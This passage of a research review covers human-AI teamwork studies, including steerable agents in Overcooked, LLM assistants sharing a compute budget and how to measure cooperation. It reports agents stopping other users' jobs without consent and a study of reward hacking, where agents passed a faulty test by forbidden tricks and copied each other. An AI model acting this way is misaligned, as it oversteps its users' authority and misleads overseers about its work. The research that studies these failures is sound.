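where the sum runs over the other cooks. Here ωⱼ is the predicted probability that cook j will take the salient action within four steps, based on the situation alone, and qᵢⱼ is the same prediction once the algorithm also knows what cook i has just done. Suppose cook 1 puts an onion on the counter. This raises the probability for cook 2 from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers it for cook 3 from 0.3 to 0.2. Cook 1 receives (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, because only increases count. A small additional bonus, modelled on MEP's, keeps the five teams' conventions different.

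Rewarding handoffs directly, though simpler, lowered scores in three-cook Pipeline. Teams with a bonus for each handoff averaged 48.0, compared with 105.1 for teams with no bonus and 155.5 for teams with the influence reward. Some of the teams with the handoff bonus kept exchanging items without making any soup.

A second network, the **team predictor**, reads the last 20 steps of play, including each cook's position, direction, held object and action. It learns to identify which of the five teams produced them. Given play from a new team, it outputs a probability p(m) for each team m in the pool, which shows how closely the current play resembles that team's. It also outputs a summary of the play, which is an input to the agent's policy.

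**The steering reward.** Each team in the pool has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it did in the game. The quality of the current play is

Q = Σₘ p(m) S(m)

and the steering reward is the improvement over the next ten steps:

r_steer = max(Q(ten steps later) − Q(now), 0)

Suppose the pool had only two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If the current play has a 20% resemblance to the better team and 80% to the worse one, Q is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the resemblance is 70% and 30% ten steps later, Q rises to 0.75 and the steering reward is the increase of 0.25. Training adds half of this to the game's reward. There is no penalty when quality falls, so an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the play get worse and then better. The low weight reduces the incentive to do this.

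Sheng and Paleja train one agent for each position in the team, with partners from the pool. They then train a single network to imitate all these agents, so it can take any position.

#### Two people and one agent

Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people. Ten were each paired with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Each pair or team played nine games of 400 steps, covering every combination of three kitchens and three agents (IBTS, MEP and GAMMA). The players could not talk, and the game waited at every step until everyone had chosen an action, so the agents gained nothing from fast reactions.

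With two people, IBTS teams averaged 479.1 points in a three-player version of Forced Coordination, against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both comparisons). A complete soup earned 34 points in this study, so the lead over MEP was a little more than one soup per game. The paper reports no significant gain in the other two kitchens, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages, but with ten teams the study could easily have missed a modest one.

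The pairs showed a different pattern. Their significant gain was in Pipeline, where IBTS scored 251.4, MEP 217.0 and GAMMA 173.7, so it is hard to say which kinds of kitchen suit the method. It is also unclear from the study whether steering caused the gains, because no one played with a version of IBTS without the steering reward. In the teams of three, people trusted the agents less than they trusted each other.

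The quality scores come from the game's reward, so the agent would steer people towards a high score even if they had other aims. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could disrupt the coordination between people or put the task ahead of their preferences. The influence reward is also technically harder to scale because it needs a prediction for every ordered pair of teammates, or 6 for three cooks, 12 for four and 90 for ten. The researchers tested it in simulation with up to four cooks. It raised the average score in all three four-cook kitchens, but ordinary self-play did better in three simpler kitchens with three cooks.

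### One agent for each user

Large groups can also form without anyone designing a team. If several people each have an assistant that can use a shared calendar or budget, the assistants have to deal with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with agents built on large language models, each serving one user, and compared these groups with a single coordinator that served all the users.

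In one of the four test environments, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for computing jobs. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), but the budget was 100 million. The users described deadlines and consequences, and the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. The table gives the average scores for two Anthropic models.

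| Who runs the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages between agents | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams also had more idle members. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. That is about 2.6 active agents in the small teams and 1.6 in the large ones. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The small and large teams worked on different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop. Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

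The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher scores than other episodes of the same scenario. A group can therefore score well even when some users' agents override others.

#### What helped

Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the score at every team size. A lead that was also instructed to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator at four and eight users, but not at sixteen. The comparison favours the lead somewhat, because only the lead was instructed to put the budget where it would do the most good.

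Leadership without a clear rule could worsen a team's results. In another environment, four agents tried to get software changes approved before a release, but there was too little testing capacity for all the changes. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the teams' results from 65% to 38% of the best plan's result with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. When the lead and the other agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the last item at the start, the teams reached 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did just as well without a lead.

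Explicit procedures also helped in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. The agents often left a patient unbooked even when they had all the relevant facts. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to offer patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, reached 84.3% and 74.2%.

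In the remaining environment, agents placed a group order or booking, and messages often arrived too late. The agent that confirmed the order had nearly always been sent the key request, but had it in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed episodes and blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request survived in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed. Letting only a lead confirm the order made almost no difference (47.4%). This suggests that a lead helps when nobody is setting priorities but does little about unread messages.

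Scripts or Claude models played all the users in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a real person would notice a problem and step in. The agents were general-purpose models that had not trained together for the task, so their failures are weak evidence about teams trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate. The failures are still a warning about assistants that share a workspace without having trained together.

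### How cheating spreads

In a large team, agents may also learn bad habits from each other, such as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass the test, so using one counted as reward hacking. Agents could see their teammates' earlier code.

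Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Each agent saw six neighbours' previous code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The number of agents did not cause the cheating by itself. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But in a large network, one agent's example can spread to more agents. If each agent has six neighbours and their circles don't overlap, the example can reach 6 others within one round, 36 within two and 186 within three.

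Comparing neighbours with other agents can't prove that cheating caused more cheating, because neighbours also share other influences. Vaid supports the causal claim with smaller experiments that changed only what agents could see. In one series, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% did after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one of these cheats went on to cheat. A team may therefore need to hide the work it rejects.

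Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they held the cheating rate to 12% instead of 30%. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But when the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The networks used only GPT-5.6-luna, and models differ. In a small-team experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No people worked in these teams, and the agents' weights stayed fixed, so the agents were copying what they saw, not learning by reinforcement.

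### A hundred cars among human drivers

Learned controllers have worked among far more people on a highway. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the cars. An automated car that drives more steadily than the car in front can weaken the wave and smooth the traffic behind it.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a test on a circular track with 21 cars, one of which could drive itself. When people drove all the cars, a traffic wave formed and became stable after about 90 seconds. The wave disappeared soon after the researchers switched on that one car's automatic control, although people were still driving the other 20, and came back when they switched the control off.

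The field test put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on the I-24 highway near Nashville, Tennessee. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe it as the largest test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic up to 2023. The fleet included Nissan, GM and Toyota cars, and the team could send its algorithms to all three makes at once, according to INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research.

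The researchers trained the controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation before putting them on the road. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the controllers use only what a car can measure with radar and cameras. Jang and colleagues scaled up single-agent learning, which avoids the explosion of combinations. A car that responds to the traffic in front of it doesn't need to know what types of driver are behind it or how many automated cars are on the road.

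Jang and colleagues describe smoother traffic flow as a benefit of the learned controller. As part of the same large experiment, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) tested one Toyota with a controller that engineers had written by hand, and used 276 roadside cameras to reconstruct the paths of the cars around it. The variance in speed fell by around 50% among the cars up to 600 metres behind. This result shows that a single car can smooth real rush-hour traffic, but it can't be credited to reinforcement learning.

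The highway test involved many agents and people, and vehicles of different makes. But it required much less of both the agents and the people than a shared kitchen does. The surrounding drivers only had to follow the car in front, as they would have done anyway. They did not need to know they were part of an experiment, agree on a plan or tell the cars what they wanted.

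## What would count as evidence that people and agents cooperate?

The claim that a goal map helps people and agents cooperate in large mixed systems contains at least four claims: that the team does better than its members would without each other, that the agent adapts to the person as well as the person to the agent, that people's control over the goals causes the improvement, and that the result holds for new people, new goals and larger teams. Each claim needs a different comparison, so an experiment can support one and leave the others open.

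### Does the team do better than its members?

A common measure divides the mixed team's average score by that of the best alternative:

C = X_mixed / max(X_people, X_agents)

X_people and X_agents are the average scores of all-human and all-agent teams of the same size as the mixed team. If all-human teams serve 10 soups, all-agent teams serve 16 and mixed teams serve 14, C is 14/16 = 0.875. Replacing one person with an agent raises the score, but replacing both raises it more. The teams need to be the same size because an extra player usually raises the score even without cooperation, as when a person joined the agent in the goal-map test and the score roughly doubled. The score also has to measure what people want, or an all-agent team can get the highest score by making the wrong soup.

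Mixed teams often fail this test. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) and argue that the review was too pessimistic. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each decision, so most people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

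Berger and colleagues measure a team's gain over its better partner alone, in standard deviations. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the average gain was −0.31. With both explanations and feedback it was +0.30, but that average comes from only 24 results and has a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback within an experiment, so the difference may have other causes. Most of the studies also concerned advice on decisions, which is simpler than sharing a kitchen. Even so, an experiment that gives people no practice may underestimate what a team can do.

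*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of team at checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. People with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people alone.

The comparison can also depend on how hard the task is. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, gave software tasks to teams of language-model agents, made up of a planner that reads the requirements, an executor that changes the code and a verifier that approves the result. Teams beat a single agent by 15.7 percentage points on the tasks where the single agent did worst, and trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the easier ones. The average gain was only 0.5 points, so a study could find that teams help or hurt depending on which tasks it uses.

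Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 people. Some worked alone, some with two agents, and some in teams of three people.

| | One person | One person and two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions declared a success by the participants | not recorded | 16 | 11 |
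| Sessions that passed every automatic check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |

People who worked with agents mostly approved the agents' work within a few minutes, and usually declared success when the work still had faults. The number of complete passes may be too low, because the researchers could not fully recreate the test environment when grading. The figures also don't show which kind of team is best, because the groups did different tasks and the three-person teams had mostly hard ones. But the sessions do show why an experiment should record what people do, since a person who takes two actions in a session may have contributed almost nothing to a good result.

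### Does the agent adapt to the person?

A team's score can rise over several games just because the person learns the agent's habits. Researchers can measure the agent's contribution by erasing its memory of the person halfway through a session, or by replacing that memory with one of somebody else. If the score falls, the agent had learned something useful about this person, and if nothing changes, the person probably did most of the adapting. Some agents have no lasting memory but still adapt from moment to moment, for instance by moving out of a partner's way. Researchers can test these agents by checking whether they act differently in the same situation when their partners have different habits.

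Raw scores are a poor guide to how well an agent adapts to its partner, because some partners are weaker than others. *JaxAHT* therefore divides the team's return by the best return that any agent could get with that partner. An agent that scores 60 with a weak partner, when 80 is possible, gets 0.75, while an agent that scores 100 with a strong partner, when 200 is possible, gets 0.5.

The best possible return is hard to find. The researchers estimated it by training an agent with each test partner alone, but some agents trained with many partners later beat these estimates. Those agents had apparently learned skills from varied partners that are hard to learn from just one. The method also needs a partner that can play millions of steps, so it can't be used with people.

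### Does steering cause the gain?

Suppose a team does better with a steerable agent than with an ordinary one. People may have chosen good goals for the agent, but they may also have played better because they could see what it was about to do. To separate these effects, researchers can keep the agent's network fixed and change only the goals it receives. The scores below are invented to show the reasoning.

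| Condition | Goals the agent receives | What people see | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Chosen and changed by the team's own people | The goals | 100 |
| Replayed | Recorded from another team with the same orders | The goals | 92 |
| Replayed and hidden | The same recording | Nothing | 85 |
| Fixed | One sensible goal for the whole game | The goal | 88 |
| Random | Goals that change as often as in the live condition, but at random | The goals | 70 |
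| None | A neutral input, so the agent decides for itself | Nothing | 80 |

Teams score 20 points higher with live goals than with no goal, but control accounts for only 8 of those points, the difference between live and replayed goals. Showing people the goals adds 7 points (92 − 85), and giving the agent sensible goals that nobody on the team chose adds 5 (85 − 80). Live goals also beat a fixed goal by 12 points, which suggests that changing goals during the game helps. The low score with random goals suggests that the agent acts on its input, because the content of the goals would not matter if random goals worked as well as live ones.

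McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, ran an experiment much like this with 116 people in Overcooked-AI. Their agent has settings that encourage or discourage putting onions in pots, plating soup, and delivering it. Each participant played with three versions of the agent. In one, the person chose the settings before each round. In another, the person could see random settings but not change them. In the third, the settings were random and hidden.

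The table shows how much higher people rated the agent than they did when its settings were hidden. Ratings were on a 21-step scale, and the analysis adjusted for the score and the agent's settings.

| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings that people could not change | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings that people chose | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

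Seeing the settings was enough to make the agent more predictable. People found it clearly more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings themselves. The study therefore separates the effects of seeing the settings from those of choosing them, but only on people's opinions. It also involved one person at a time and kept the settings fixed during each round, so it did not test whether people benefit from steering an agent while it works.

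In an earlier experiment with 59 people, McDonald and Gonzalez set all of a steerable agent's controls to neutral, hid them, and compared the agent with one trained by ordinary self-play. The steerable agent scored higher in four of the five kitchens even though nobody steered it. Training with many different settings had exposed it to many styles of play, much like training with a partner population. A researcher who compared a steerable agent with an ordinary one would wrongly attribute this benefit to steering, so the comparison without goals should use the same trained network.

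### From cross-play to field use

Researchers have five main ways to test cooperation, listed here from the furthest from real use to the closest:

1. Cross-play is cheap and exposes a reliance on conventions, but involves no human behaviour.
2. Human proxies bring in some human habits, as far as the proxy resembles people.
3. Live pairs of one person and one agent include real learning, surprise and frustration.
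4. Teams with several people and several agents also include conflicting requests and coordination between the people.
5. Field use adds long periods of time, real consequences and people who have their own reasons for being there.

Tests without people can help researchers decide which agents to try with people. Strouse and colleagues used unfamiliar simulated partners this way, and Kang and colleagues tested their agents with other agents, a human proxy and real people. However, tests without people may rank the agents in the wrong order. Simmons and colleagues plan to check whether rankings from cross-play still hold with people.

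A more realistic test is not always better evidence. If a warehouse introduces steerable robots and output rises, the cause may be the robots, a new manager or a quieter season. A controlled experiment with pairs can rule out the other explanations, but its result may not apply to the warehouse. Hughes and Habli sorted the human-AI teams in their review into five types, which differ in how the members depend on each other, who leads and how they communicate. They question whether findings from one type apply to another.

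The claim that a result holds elsewhere therefore needs its own test. Researchers have to set aside some people, goals and team sizes before they build the system, and use them only in the final experiment.

### How well do stand-ins represent people?

A network trained to imitate people often does badly in situations missing from its data. This is a serious problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compares four imitation networks with human proxies, which are agents meant to stand in for people. The proxies were made by training such networks further with reinforcement learning while keeping their play close to that of humans. When playing with copies of themselves, the imitation networks scored zero in 11% to 76% of games, compared with less than 0.4%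 for the proxies.

The proxies also played well with the imitation networks, which suggests that the proxies had kept human conventions, but this is only indirect evidence that they resemble people. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) warns that the usual proxies in Overcooked-AI do not represent the diversity of human players. An agent that does well with an average player may still fail with everyone who plays differently.

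Language models can also stand in for people. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested three models in a game where two hunters each choose between a stag, worth 5 points if both go for it, and a hare, worth 1 point to a hunter alone. The study compared the models' choices in 15 situations with those of expert judges and 30 ordinary participants. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The two larger models scored 0.60 and 0.58 against the experts, while the participants scored 0.07.

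The models agreed with experts, which Justus and Baber present as a success. But the participants chose very differently from the experts, so the models are poor substitutes for them. Telling a model to be cautious or bold changed its choices. A researcher could use such instructions to create varied partners, but would still need data from people to know how common each type is.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers with airline and shopping requests, gave the same 165 tasks to 31 language models, and scored how closely the models resembled the people. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely objected to mistakes, so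 the customer-service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Stronger models have appeared since, but in this study more capable models did not reliably resemble people more closely.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated shoppers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent tested only with simulated shoppers could serve these groups worse than its results suggest.

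These studies involved conversations rather than shared physical tasks, so errors in a kitchen may differ. But they suggest using a proxy to compare agents only after showing that it ranks some of them in the same order as people do.

### Equal training and equal speed

Training methods are also hard to compare fairly, because researchers often spend more effort on their own method than on the ones they compare it with. The *JaxAHT* benchmark reduces this problem by giving methods of the same kind the same number of training steps on each task. For most methods, the researchers also tried 140 combinations of settings per task and chose the best by testing them with a separate group of partners before the final test. Poor settings could greatly lower a method's score, so a new method can look better than it is when compared with a badly tuned one.

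No method came first on every task. Fictitious co-play, from 2021, was among the three strongest overall and did surprisingly well compared with methods designed to improve on it. Another comparison tested whether agents benefit from extra networks that model their teammates. The stronger of two such methods did much better than an ordinary agent in both Overcooked kitchens tested, where partners need to take different roles. The extra networks made little difference on simple food-gathering tasks and lowered the score in a small version of Hanabi. All the test partners were programs, some derived from human data, so these rankings may change with human partners.

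An agent's speed can distort a comparison even when its training stays the same. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested one self-play agent in Overcooked-AI at two speeds. In one experiment, 91 people played with the agent at its normal speed of one action per frame. In another, 85 people played with the same agent slowed to human pace. The researchers also tested 62 pairs of people, as well as pairs of agents.

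| | Normal speed | Human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pair's score divided by the best unmixed pair's score | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Pairs of agents compared with pairs of people | Agents scored higher | No significant difference |
| Division of work in mixed pairs | The person did more of every job | The agent did more with onions, the person more plating and delivery |

Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent led to a clearer division of work but did not improve the team's overall performance. Mixed pairs scored below pairs of people at both speeds. The ratio of the mixed pairs' score to the best unmixed pair's score rose almost sixfold, but this ratio also rises when the best unmixed pair gets worse. That happened here because slowing the agents removed their lead over people. For example, a mixed pair that serves 6 soups has a ratio of 0.13 if two fast agents serve 46, and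 0.75 if the best unmixed pair serves 8.

The study shows that speed alone can determine whether agents seem better than people, and can change how a mixed team divides its work. When an experiment compares a fast agent with a slow one, researchers can't attribute the difference in results to the training method. The agent in the study had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so practice with slower partners might have helped it.

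### Why scores and ratings diverge

People sometimes dislike an agent that scores as well as the alternative. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with a learned agent and a rule-based one without knowing which was which. The scores were no better with the learned agent, and people found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team did well, according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*

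A larger study of the same game found that learned agents can be popular. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Some of the most popular agents had learned by a method designed to avoid private conventions. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's score in cross-play with agents built by other methods did not predict its rating.

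Obvious mistakes seem to explain part of the gap. Participants could press a button to flag a move that looked questionable. Of the flagged moves in which the agent played a card, 43% were cards that the agent should have known it could not play. Such a move may do the team little harm, but it gives the person a reason to stop trusting the agent. A good move can also look like a mistake because its benefit comes later.

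People may care about more than the result. In three of the five kitchens McDonald and Gonzalez studied, people tended to make the agent focus on one job, even though other settings scored as well or better. They apparently preferred a partner whose behaviour they could predict.

A team score can also hide harm to the person's own performance. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compares several agents in a target-collection task. When targets were scarce, teams scored highest with an agent that ignored the person's intentions and collected as many targets as it could, but the people themselves performed worst with this agent.

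High ratings can mislead as well. Participants in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) felt that their partners were trying to cooperate, but analysis of the games found that the teams were not using cooperative strategies. In other cases, ratings are consistent with scores. In a study of 119 people in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agent with the highest team score also got better ratings for trust and smooth teamwork than one of its two rivals.

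To show that people and agents cooperate, an experiment needs the score, people's ratings and a record of what each member did. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) provides a tested questionnaire for the ratings, so researchers don't have to write new questions for each study. Its scales were developed with data from 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and with two agents.

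### How many teams does a study need?

In a paired comparison, every team plays under both conditions and the analysis uses the difference between its two scores. The effect size d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If teams serve 2 more soups on average with a steerable agent, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4, d is 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams has to be about

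n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 2

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the 2 corrects for small samples. With d = 0.5, n is 7.84/0.25 + 2 = 33.4, so the study needs 34 teams. With ten teams, as in the study of two people with one agent, d has to be about 1.

The calculation uses the number of teams, not people, because teammates share a score. Thirty-four teams of four include 136 people but provide only 34 independent differences. Playing more games makes each team's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of independent differences.

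Ratings are more complicated because each person gives their own, but teammates who have just won or lost together tend to give similar answers. If N people are in teams of m and the correlation between teammates' ratings is ρ, the ratings carry about as much information as those of

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 40 people in ten teams of four, with ρ = 0.5, this is 40/2.5 = 16. An analysis that treats them as 40 separate people would make the result look much more certain than it is.

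Trained agents vary too, so a study should draw them from several training runs, as the 73-person study of Cross-Environment Co-Play did.

### An experiment on steerable goals

An experiment in a large online kitchen would test whether steerable goals help a large mixed team. The kitchen has three types of agent. Carriers move quickly but can't cook, cooks stay at their stations, and scouts can see the whole kitchen but carry only one item. Each person receives private orders that change during the game, and some orders compete for the same ingredients. The agents can learn about the orders only from the goals people set or by watching what people do.

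There are 48 teams at each of three sizes, with 4, 8 and 16 members. Half the members of each team are people, which makes 48 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 672 participants. With three main comparisons at each size, each tested at a stricter significance level of 5%/3, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 45 teams per size. Using 48 makes it possible to balance the order of the conditions.

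After practice games with feedback, every team plays under all six conditions from the steering comparison: live goals, replayed goals, hidden replayed goals, a fixed goal, random goals and no goal. The main comparisons are between live goals and each of three alternatives: replayed goals, a fixed goal and no goal. The steerable agents come from eight training runs, use the same networks in every condition and act at human speed. Half of the goals in the test never appear in training, and nobody who helped tune the agents takes part.

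A seventh condition uses ordinary agents, trained for the same number of steps and tuned with equal care. It checks whether steerable agents without a goal are a fair baseline or perform worse because they have come to depend on being given a goal.

The main measure is the number of orders served as the person wanted, averaged over the people in the team. The researchers also record the result for the person who did worst, because an average can hide someone the agents ignored. Other measures are how often an agent completes a new goal after a change, how many jobs other members leave undone as a result, how often members block each other, and how people rate the teamwork.

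To be able to refute the claim, researchers should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, such as half a standard deviation. The claim fails for large teams if, with 16 members, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from live goals over no goal lies entirely below that value. If steering adds nothing, a study with 48 teams has about a 93% chance of producing such an interval. A result that is not statistically significant is not enough to refute the claim, because the study may have missed a real gain.

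Live goals might do better than no goal by a useful amount, but better than replayed goals by less than that. The claim that human control causes the gain would then be false, even though it had helped to give agents sensible goals and show those goals to people. If the gain appeared in teams of 4 but disappeared in teams of 16, that would be evidence that steering works in small teams and evidence against the claim that it works in large ones.
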